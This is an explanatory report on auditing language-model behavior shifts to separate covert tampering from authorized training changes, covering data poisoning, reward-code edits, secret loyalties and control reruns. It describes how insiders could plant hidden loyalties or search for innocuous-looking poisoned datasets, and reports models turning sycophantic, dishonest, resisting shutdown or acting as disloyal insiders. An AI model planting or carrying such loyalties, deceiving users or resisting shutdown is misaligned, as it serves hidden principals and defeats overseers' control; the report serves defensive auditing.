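# Telling covert tampering from authorized training changes when a language model's behavior shifts

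## What tampering means and what an auditor has to show

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from the text so far, which word is likely to come next. Its behavior depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI update their models often, and each version behaves somewhat differently. A new version might refuse more medical questions than its predecessor, write shorter answers or do worse at algebra. A behavior shift occurs when a measured behavior changes between two versions by more than a stated threshold. Most shifts have ordinary causes, but a few might occur because someone with access to the training data secretly added material to make the model favor a company, a political party or a state. An auditor, who may work for the developer, an outside firm or a government, has to find out whether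 a shift came from such tampering or from an ordinary cause.

In an invented case, a model helps homeowners compare heat pumps. In 1,000 test comparisons, the old version recommends a manufacturer called Norvane 220 times. The new version recommends it 320 times, and somebody asks why.

### Post-training, step by step

Training has two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict trillions of words of text, which makes it good at imitating text but not at acting as an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and preferences, and by reinforcement learning. A training recipe specifies each run completely: the starting weights, the data and their order, the reward models, the code, the settings and the random seeds. The data mix is the part of the recipe that lists the datasets and their proportions. During the run, the developer saves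 copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Developers publish little about who approves changes to any of this, and the approval process may well be looser in practice than a formal chart would suggest.

Fine-tuning on example answers comes first. People or other models write good answers to sample requests, and training adjusts the weights to make each written answer more probable. An insider could add, reword or delete examples, or could raise the setting for how often the run repeats one dataset without changing any examples. The dataset's owner would naturally approve changes to the examples, and the owner of the data mix would approve changes to the repetition setting.

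A preference pair consists of two answers to one request and a label that marks the better one. An insider might be able to change the model's behavior without writing anything, by flipping the labels on pairs that mention Norvane or dropping the pairs in which Norvane loses. The manager of the labeling work would normally approve changes to the pairs, but is unlikely to read every label.

The developer uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, r. Under the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so if A scores one point higher, raters should prefer it about 73% of the time. Some developers also have a language model grade answers against written criteria. An insider could corrupt the pairs, replace the reward model's file, edit a criterion, or change the code to add a term to the score.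 The reinforcement learning team and its code reviewers would be responsible for approving changes to any of these.

During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model gives each one a score r, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model. If training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, the probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). A small bonus can therefore change the model's behavior substantially. Suppose β is 0.1 and an insider adds 0.05 to the score of every answer that recommends Norvane. The odds of such an answer rise by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.65, so a 22% chance becomes a 32% chance. One constant in one file would account for the whole Norvane shift. The person who leads the run would normally approve its settings, including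 β and the choice of practice requests, but an insider could alter those too.

When training ends, somebody could replace the file that holds the model's weights. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on defending models against covert modification, treats this "model swap" as a more serious threat than crude edits to the weights. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model's prediction error rise sharply above that of the logged checkpoints.

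### One shift, three origins

The Norvane shift could be an authorized change that worked as intended. In that case, the old version kept repeating an outdated story about faulty Norvane compressors, so a product team wrote 400 corrected answers to increase recommendations of Norvane, and the owner of the data mix approved them.

The shift could also be an unforeseen effect of an authorized change. The developer may have approved a new reward model that favors answers with detailed technical support, without thinking about heat pumps. Norvane, unlike its rivals, publishes a full manual for every product, so the new reward model could favor answers that recommend Norvane.

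In the tampering version, an engineer with a stake in Norvane added the 0.05 bonus to the reward code, inside a change described as "speed improvements". The engineer could instead have slipped in the same 400 answers that the product team wrote in the innocent version, and then even the training data would be identical.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, mentions a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and the person was Musk. xAI said the behavior was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. That explanation may well be right, but the behavior would look much the same if it were wrong, so it is hard for outsiders to determine the cause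 from the behavior alone.

Definitions of tampering differ slightly, and the differences matter when someone's job depends on them. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines tampering as an "intentional but unauthorized act" that modifies a system, its intended behavior or its data. A narrower definition suits an accusation better: tampering is a deliberate change to data, rewards, code or weights whose content or purpose is hidden from the people entitled to approve it. An authorized change is one that those people knew about and approved.

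Two episodes at xAI fall on opposite sides of the narrower definition, or close to it. Both involved changes to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, and not to its training. In February 2025 users found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. That is tampering by NIST's definition, but probably not by the narrower one, since the employee put the line where any user could read it. Three months later Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification." Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company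 as saying that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The fuller statement in VentureBeat says the edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Circumventing a review is much closer to concealment than forgetting to ask for one. In both episodes, though, investigators could find the instruction in plain English, which they couldn't do if the change were in the model's weights.

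The narrower definition also covers approved changes whose purpose was hidden from the approver, which the word "unauthorized" might not cover. For example, the engineer could get a signature for the 400 answers by describing them as customer-service data.

### Four questions

To call the Norvane shift tampering, an auditor has to answer four questions:

1. Size: is the shift larger than ordinary variation?
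2. Cause: which input to training produced it?
3. Authorization: did the people entitled to approve that input know about it, and did they approve it?
4. Intent: did somebody do this deliberately and conceal it?

Test scores are direct evidence of the size of a behavior shift. With 1,000 comparisons per version, the standard error of the difference between 22% and 32% is about 2 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about five standard errors. Chance in the selection of test questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Chance in training still could, because the same recipe run twice with different random seeds produces somewhat different models, and this standard error doesn't account for that variation.

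Scores can also help identify the cause when the auditor can compare models. If a model trained without the 400 answers recommends Norvane 220 times and a model trained with them recommends it 320 times, the answers are a likely cause of the increase.

Tests of the model do not settle whether a change was authorized, however good they are. Training computes the weights from the inputs, and a test computes a score from the weights. Neither computation depends on whether someone signed an approval form. If D is everything that went into the run and S is any score, then P(S | D, approved) = P(S | D, not approved), so an auditor who already knows D learns nothing about approval from S. Authorization is a fact about people and what they knew, and the evidence for it is in review logs, messages and testimony.

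An auditor who does not know D can learn a little from behavior, since some behaviors suggest inputs that nobody would plausibly approve. If the model recommended Norvane only when a request contained a certain nonsense string, it would be hard to think of an innocent origin. There could still be one, because safety researchers plant such triggers, with permission, in test models known as model organisms, and one of their datasets could end up in a production run by mistake.

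An auditor has to show intent separately, because an unapproved change can cause a real shift in behavior without being tampering, as when an engineer loads the wrong file by mistake. A false description of the change, a deleted log or an undeclared shareholding would suggest tampering.

### Integrity and secret loyalty

Tampering violates what information security calls integrity, which means that a system and its data remain authentic and uncorrupted. The field's other two aims are confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the system's secrets) and availability (the system works when people need it). Banerjee and Aarne define the integrity of an AI system as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", which covers changes made by the well-meaning xAI employee as well as the spy. They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, and subversion,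 which makes the model advance the attacker's interests.

Secret loyalty is the form of subversion that worries researchers most. A model with a secret loyalty has been deliberately given an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person, company or state, called the principal. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses the extreme case, in which advanced systems with such a loyalty help the principal seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* contrasts secret loyalties with those a developer discloses in its model spec, the public document on how a model should behave, where customers and critics can at least argue about them.

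Secret loyalties vary in how many situations activate them and in how freely the model chooses its actions. In the narrowest case, a password makes a coding model insert one particular security hole. In the broadest, the model looks for chances to help the principal in every conversation and picks whatever action would serve best. Other loyalties are broad in only one of these ways. A model might make the same recommendation of Norvane in every conversation about heating, or wait for a password and then improvise. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and agency for the broadest kind, but thought models might gain both in the near future.

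Researchers have already built models with narrow secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that encourage extreme acts on behalf of a chosen politician, but only with users who already hold extreme views useful to that politician. The paper defines such a loyalty as a measurable rise, relative to a baseline, in the probability of outputs that favor the principal (here, the politician), which occurs only when the activation condition is present. If the condition occurs in one request out of 10,000, the favoring behavior can go from never to always on those requests while its overall rate rises by only a hundredth of a percentage point. An auditor who tests without the condition will find no shift.

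Tampering doesn't always involve a secret loyalty; sabotage is one example. A secret loyalty could also be authorized inside a company, if its leaders formally agreed to train a hidden preference for the company's interests without telling customers. Whether that counts as tampering depends on who is entitled to approve it under the law, contracts and company rules. An auditor needs to know this before opening the logs.

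### Why insiders

An outsider can poison pre-training data by posting text on the public internet and hoping that a developer collects it. Post-training data mostly come from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne argue that poisoning them generally takes inside access. Outsiders can sometimes do it too. If a developer trains on user ratings, for example, a crowd of users could reward wrong answers. An insider can also study the filters meant to catch bad data and write examples that pass. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less strictly than web text because they expect attacks on the web text.

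*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists malicious modification of internal models by employees and contractors among the risks that developers should report to regulators. It notes that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. There are few public reports of insiders altering training. The closest case is ByteDance's lawsuit against a former doctoral intern surnamed Tian. TechNode (2024) reports the company's claim that he tampered with the code of an internal training project in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance is seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages. Insurance Journal (2024) describes the alleged conduct as deliberate sabotage of the team's training tasks. These are a plaintiff's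 allegations, and they describe sabotage without identifying anyone Tian was acting for.

Theft cases are better documented than tampering cases and show how few security controls an insider has to break. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) discusses Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Ding moved more than 1,000 files out of Google's systems with routine credentials and approved tools. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, former employees say that anyone who could access OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. The company says it invests heavily in defenses against insiders. An insider who only reads the code hasn't tampered with it, but could learn what the filters miss.

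Both junior and senior staff have opportunities to tamper. Junior engineers handle the data and the training runs directly, and few people watch them. Executives can override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and pressure reviewers. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) also treats AI models as potential insiders, citing laboratory tests in which models behaved as a disloyal employee might, sometimes in ways that would widen their access or help them avoid detection. A coding agent with permission to edit a training pipeline could alter the next model's data, and it would be harder to say whether "deliberate" applies to that change.

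### What the auditor can get at

How many of the four questions an auditor can answer depends on access.

| Access | What it allows | Questions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Comparing the answers of two versions | Size, if the old version is still running |
| Weights | Comparing checkpoints and searching inside the model | Size; clues to cause |
| Training data | Finding the examples or labels that could explain the shift | Candidates for cause |
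| Records | Seeing who made a change, how they described it and who approved it | Authorization; part of intent |
| Power to retrain | Repeating the run with and without a suspect input | Size against run-to-run variation; cause |

Security writers call the first of these black-box access and the second white-box access. Banerjee and Aarne think black-box tests are unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors and that white-box methods often find what those tests miss. They recommend combining these methods with audits of the training data. An auditor can have the access described in one row without having the others. A court might obtain the records but never see the weights, while an outside laboratory might have only the weights of an openly published model. Retraining is usually the most expensive because it takes the data, the code and a lot of computing power, and an outside auditor will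 often have to ask the developer to do it.

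## How approved changes alter behavior that nobody meant to alter

In the innocent version of the Norvane case, a new reward model gave higher scores to detailed technical support and so accidentally favored one manufacturer. Real accidents like this have been larger and stranger, and some took months to explain. They matter to an auditor because a suspicious-looking shift is evidence of tampering only if approved changes rarely produce similar shifts.

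### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, ChatGPT users complained that the new GPT-5.1 model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started counting the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to count that too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't cause much alarm, because a "little goblin" in a metaphor is harmless and no test score had collapsed in a way that pointed to a particular change.

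A few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and this time OpenAI looked at which users were seeing these mentions. ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, Nerdy, put an instruction before the conversation telling the model to be playful and "unapologetically nerdy". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did elsewhere.

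The instruction explained part of this, since a playful character might well talk about goblins, but not why the habit grew from one release to the next. OpenAI suspected the training that teaches models to follow personality instructions, and it used its coding agent, Codex, to check. Codex compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave the creature answers higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the answers had come from different tasks, a batch of questions about fantasy games could have produced both the goblins and the high scores.

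That reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked the rate of mentions during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The same weights process both kinds of request, so a habit that training reinforces in one setting can carry over to another.

The habit of mentioning goblins also spread by a slower route, because developers reuse their models' answers as examples for later fine-tuning. The reward favored playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model wrote more answers with goblins in them. Some of these went into the next fine-tuning set, where they looked like ordinary good writing. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It then found raccoons, trolls, ogres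 and pigeons as well, though most mentions of frogs turned out to be legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction bans talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request.

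The comparison of reward scores is the best evidence for the cause because it links the behavior to a known input, and reinforcement learning makes a model produce more of what the reward favors. But the link is still a correlation, and OpenAI doesn't report training a model the same way without the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the increase the reward caused. The fall in goblin mentions after mid-March doesn't isolate the reward's effect either, since retiring the Nerdy personality also removed its instruction.

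An outsider could have found the first clue by asking the same thousand questions under each personality and counting the creatures mentioned in the answers. Codex users could also read the instruction against goblins, because Codex kept it in a file on their computers. But nobody outside OpenAI could score answers with the Nerdy reward or search the fine-tuning data. Researchers can search a model's training data when it is public, as with the harmful compliance found in OLMo 2, an open model. An outsider who had only GPT-5.5 to test could not have found even the first clue, because there was no longer a Nerdy setting to compare with the others.

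If the favored word had been "Norvane", the mentions would still have clustered in one setting, the reward audit would have found the signal, and the habit would have spread to other settings and to the next model. OpenAI's investigation is a good example of how to find a cause, but its steps wouldn't have shown whether an engineer had been careless or dishonest.

### Several approved changes at once

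The goblins had one main source, but sometimes several approved changes together produce a shift that none would produce alone. The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that teams test many small post-training adjustments separately and then combine them into one updated model. The sycophantic update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward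 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer to be agreed with.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below a candid one, and two new signals each score it 0.3 above. Under the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, with β again at 0.1 and even odds at the start, the model flatters less than 1% of the time with the primary signal alone. Adding either new signal raises this to about 12%. Adding both raises it to 73%, because the total now favors flattery, so an auditor would be wrong to attribute the shift to either new signal alone.

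OpenAI had also tested the combined model. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the model. None of the tests that decided the launch measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behavior discourage it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

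By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

An outside observer might have suspected that the shift was deliberate. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle, so it gave no advance notice, and its release notes said little about the changes. There was also a possible motive, since flattery might keep people using a product. An accident is more plausible, partly because OpenAI reversed the update within days and published an embarrassing account of it. But that account is the company's own, and it doesn't report any training runs that left out one change at a time.

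People approved each of the changes, but not the sycophancy they produced together. Under the narrower definition of tampering, the sycophancy is an unforeseen effect of authorized changes, because nobody hid the content or purpose of an input. An insider could exploit this change-by-change approval by proposing a useful-looking signal, describing its content accurately, and not mentioning how it would combine with a colleague's. That would be tampering, because the insider hid the signal's purpose.

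### Changes with no training at all

A model's behavior can change while its weights stay the same. Altered prompts did this to Grok, and hardware or code faults can do it during serving, the process of running a finished model for users. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in serving Claude, the company's family of models, between August and early September 2025.

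The first problem began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced load between servers made this misrouting far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again.

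A misconfiguration on August 25 caused the second fault. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Others got obvious syntax errors in their code.

The third bug was the hardest to find. A model chooses each word by computing probabilities for the next word and sampling from the most likely ones. Anthropic's code used a fast approximate method to find those words. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates the code for the chips, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but engineers removed it in late August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether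 debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems for weeks, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

Some of these symptoms resemble what an auditor would expect from a hidden disposition. The same users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, which could look like targeting. A fault that changes when someone turns on debugging tools could look like a model that behaves differently under observation. The auditor can fairly easily run the saved weights of both versions on one trusted setup, with the same system prompt and sampling settings. If the shift disappears, training didn't cause it. Somebody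 could still have interfered with the servers on purpose, but the evidence for that would be in the serving code rather than the data mix.

### Broad effects of narrow training data

Training on a narrow task can change behavior that has no obvious connection with the task. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites the best-known example, earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on code with security holes made models act against their developers' intentions well outside programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In another experiment, training on outdated names of birds led a model to act as if it were living in the 19th century.

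Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect of insecure code to fine-tuning that degrades the internal structures on which the model's good behavior depends. Another explanation is that a language model can imitate many characters, and fine-tuning selects the ones most likely to have written the examples. An assistant that gives people unsafe code without a warning is more likely to be careless or malicious than helpful, so training on such code makes the model act more like careless and malicious characters in every context.

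If the second explanation is roughly right, reading the data one example at a time is a poor way to predict the result. Suppose a dataset has 150 examples, and each is 5% more likely to come from one character than from another. No reader would notice so small a difference, but together the examples multiply the odds in favor of the first character by 1.05^150, or about 1,500. Fine-tuning doesn't follow this rule exactly, but the arithmetic shows how data could have a large effect even if no single example looks wrong.

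Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in standing up to adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, which didn't show the same misaligned behavior in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. Opus 4.8 was also worse at running the business. At the highest effort setting it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and Anthropic says it was easier to scam and negotiated less well.

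This is decent evidence that the business training mattered, though the two models differed in other ways. An auditor who saw only the balances might suspect sabotage, even though the company had deliberately removed training that made its model dishonest.

Smaller side effects also appear in research with a different purpose. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how their answers would change without a hint or other cue. The training also changed the answers themselves, including how readily the models deferred to users and which requests they refused. A penalty for departing from the original behavior reduced the drift but didn't eliminate it.

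### Harmless-looking datasets

These examples came from accidents or from researchers building datasets by hand, so there were only dozens of them. Ye and colleagues automated the search for datasets that read like ordinary post-training data but make a model show a chosen behavior that a reader would not expect from the data. They chose eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown, recommending self-harm, threatening the user and acting distressed.

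Each candidate dataset had about 150 requests and answers. The search fine-tuned a small open model, with 1.7 billion weights, on each candidate and used a second model to judge whether the behavior had become more common. One method kept the most successful dataset descriptions, had a language model edit them slightly, and repeated the process. Another trained a model to rewrite the answers in real post-training data. Two others used a "teacher" model instructed to hold the chosen trait, one to write innocuous answers and the other to select existing answers that the trait made slightly more likely.

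The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, of which 6,575 remained after a stricter judge reviewed the fine-tuned models' answers. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it answers criticism with repetitive apologies. The effects often carried over to other models. Ye and colleagues trained five more models, the largest with 14 billion weights, and 72% of the datasets raised the target behavior in all five. The figure was 53% among the datasets whose effects were hardest to predict.

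Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick the side effect from the list of eight. Four failed an attention check, which left 21 people and 168 predictions. Many datasets caused several of the behaviors, so any of those counted as a correct answer. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Under the originally planned scoring, which counted only the intended behavior, they were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

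The researchers did somewhat better than chance, but not well enough to rely on their answers. About two thirds of the datasets in the study made models more likely to resist shutdown, so a person who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% under the looser rule and beaten the researchers. The same imbalance inflates the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the best language model in the comparison. It scored 86%, but it named the intended behavior only 57% of the time and usually said "resisting shutdown" otherwise. A reviewer at a real developer has a harder job than the researchers or the models did, because the reviewer doesn't get a list of eight possible effects.

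These results warrant caution because the datasets are synthetic and much smaller than those in commercial training, and the effects are often modest. Some effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again. The 6,575 datasets came from a search designed to find them, so we can infer very little from their number about how often an ordinary dataset has a surprising side effect. An auditor would most like to know that rate, which is still unknown.

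The study supports the engineer who says that nobody could have foreseen what a dataset would do. But Ye and colleagues produced these datasets on purpose, and an insider could run a similar search for data that pass review and make the model favor Norvane. If the 400 answers in the Norvane case read like ordinary customer service, that is therefore only weak evidence of innocence. Evidence of such a search, such as a record of hundreds of small training runs scored on recommendations of Norvane, would be much stronger evidence of guilt than anything in the answers.

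### Strange, persistent and spreading shifts

Bayes' rule helps show how much a feature of a shift should raise suspicion. The odds of tampering given the feature equal the prior odds times the ratio of the feature's probability under tampering to its probability otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that one surprising shift in 1,000 comes from tampering, and that some feature is three times as common in those cases as in the rest. Seeing the feature raises the probability of tampering to about three in 1,000. The feature alone could justify an accusation only if tampering were quite common or the feature were very rare without tampering.

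Strange behavior probably isn't good evidence of tampering. Legitimate training has led models to mention goblins and adopt Victorian manners, and an accidental serving fault put Thai characters into English answers. A competent insider would also have good reason to avoid strange behavior, because it makes people investigate. A model that recommends Norvane slightly more often, in sensible prose, would be far more useful to the insider than one that mentions Norvane in a poem about the sea. Odd behavior does deserve attention when a precise condition triggers a useful result, such as a favorable answer that appears only after a nonsense string.

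A behavior that persists after an attempted fix may look as if someone keeps reintroducing it. The goblin references persisted because the next model's training data included model-written answers containing them, and because that model was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. Suspicion would be more reasonable if the behavior returned after the developer had removed the reward, cleaned the data and retrained from weights that predate the problem. Even then, the data filter might have missed something. OpenAI first searched for goblins and gremlins, and discovered the pigeon references later.

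When a behavior spreads beyond its intended conditions, that is, if anything, mild evidence against a careful plan. Someone who wants a loyalty to activate only for certain users would avoid spread, because it makes discovery more likely. But an insider can't fully control how training generalizes any more than OpenAI could, so a clumsy attempt at a narrow loyalty might also spread. That would help the auditor, because ordinary tests could pick up traces of a behavior meant for rare conditions.

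A delay between a training change and its effect makes it harder to know whom to ask. The reward that led to the goblins was used to train a personality that GPT-5.5 never had. An auditor who examined only the people and files involved in GPT-5.5 would have found the creature words in its fine-tuning data, but not the reward that put them there. If the word had been "Norvane", the auditor might have accused whoever assembled that data, even though the person to question had worked on an earlier model.

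## Control runs that measure ordinary variation and isolate a cause

In the goblin and sycophancy cases, somebody noticed an odd behavior and traced it back to a cause. An auditor who can retrain the model can also repeat the training with the recipe the developer declared and check whether the behavior returns. A control run is a training run made only for comparison, using either the declared recipe or that recipe with one known change. Control runs provide the best evidence about the size and cause of a shift, but they are expensive and easy to misread.

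### When a change counts as a shift

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define a behavior shift formally. Take a series of model versions M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, where some change, such as fine-tuning or a new prompt, turns each version into the next. Choose a measure B that gives every version a number, such as the percentage of requests it refuses. A shift occurs at version t if

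|B(Mₜ) − B(Mₜ₋₁)| > ε

where ε is a threshold that depends on the measure and on what people use the model for. Their example is a medical assistant that should tell people with urgent symptoms to get help immediately. Three successive versions do so 85%, 90% and 20% of the time. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, the rise of 5 points is not a shift and the fall of 70 points is.

With a threshold of 5 points, the rise in Norvane recommendations from 22% to 32% is a shift. The auditor should choose B and ε before seeing any results, since anyone who tries enough measures and thresholds will find a shift between almost any two versions. The definition treats B as a known number, but the auditor has to estimate it from a sample of answers.

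### Testing one version against another

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for an auditor who can only query the two versions of a model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, and a scoring function gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, such as a toxicity score. The null hypothesis is that the two distributions of scores are the same, or differ by no more than a tolerance ε.

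The test is a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies it by

(1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)) / e^ε

where φ is a small neural network that looks for differences between the two sets of scores. The network learns only from earlier prompts, so it has to place each bet before the result is in. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for the usual α of 5%.

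If the versions don't differ and the tolerance is zero, φ has the same average for both, so the multiplier averages 1 and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every prompt and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with an ordinary test would produce too many false alarms.

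In the Norvane case, the test would typically need around 250 prompts, plus whatever the network needs to learn the bet. This estimate scores an answer 1 if it recommends Norvane and 0 if it doesn't, with the tolerance set to zero. Suppose the network has learned to multiply the wealth by 1.2 when only the new version recommends Norvane and by 0.8 when only the old one does. If the two versions answer independently, these cases make up about 25% and 15% of prompts, respectively. The logarithm of the wealth then grows by about 0.012 per prompt on average, and it has to reach the logarithm of 20, which is about 3.

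Richter and colleagues tried the test on three open models, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on unsafe answers, saved 10 checkpoints, and compared the toxicity of each checkpoint's answers with that of the original model's. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the least altered Llama checkpoints almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer prompts for checkpoints that had changed more. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds to generate the answers.

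The test needs a behavior that somebody can score. Richter and colleagues did not design it for backdoors, which a general set of prompts may never trigger. The more basic problem for an auditor is that the test's error guarantee covers the randomness in generating answers but not in training.

### Why "no change" is the wrong null hypothesis

Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five collections of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics, translation and describing code. They set the tolerance to the small difference that changing the sampling settings makes to the original model's output. The test flagged all five models in each of the 24 repetitions. One of the five was more toxic, and differed more from the original, than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

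No one had attacked these models. Developers update a model to change its behavior, and a test with zero tolerance is designed to detect any difference in the scores, however small, if the auditor keeps sampling. The auditor therefore has good reason to think, before collecting any data, that the hypothesis "the new version behaves like the old one" is false, so rejecting it is almost no evidence of tampering.

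Raising the tolerance is of limited help because it can prevent the test from detecting a real shift. With a tolerance of 0.05 in the Norvane case, each prompt lowers the logarithm of the auditor's wealth by 0.05, while the best possible bet raises it by only about 0.013 if the versions answer independently. The wealth would therefore shrink towards zero, even though the real gap of 10 points is about twice the tolerance. The proof that the test eventually detects a shift assumes that the bets gain enough, which they don't here. The auditor would also need to justify the tolerance by estimating how much change the declared recipe should have produced.

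A more useful null hypothesis is that the released model came from the declared recipe. To test it, the auditor has to know what the declared recipe produces.

### Ranking the released model among reruns

The auditor trains n models with the declared data, reward models, code and settings, but with new random seeds. The seeds determine things like the order of examples within a dataset and which answers the model writes during reinforcement learning. The auditor then measures B on the reruns and the released model, using the same prompts and machines.

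All of these models should start from the same pretrained weights, because a new pretraining run would add a lot of variation that has nothing to do with the update. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took 75 small pretrained models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They ran the same safety training on each one two separate times, with the examples in a different order, to produce 150 models. They measured how often these models failed to refuse prompts designed to get around their safety training. Two models that shared a pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs on the same data. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed gave 0.844, because tiny differences in how the chips do arithmetic grow during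 training.

If the released model came from the declared recipe, its score is drawn from the same distribution as the scores of the n reruns. Each of the n + 1 models is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability that the released model scores highest is 1/(n + 1). More generally, if k reruns score at least as high as the released model, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1).

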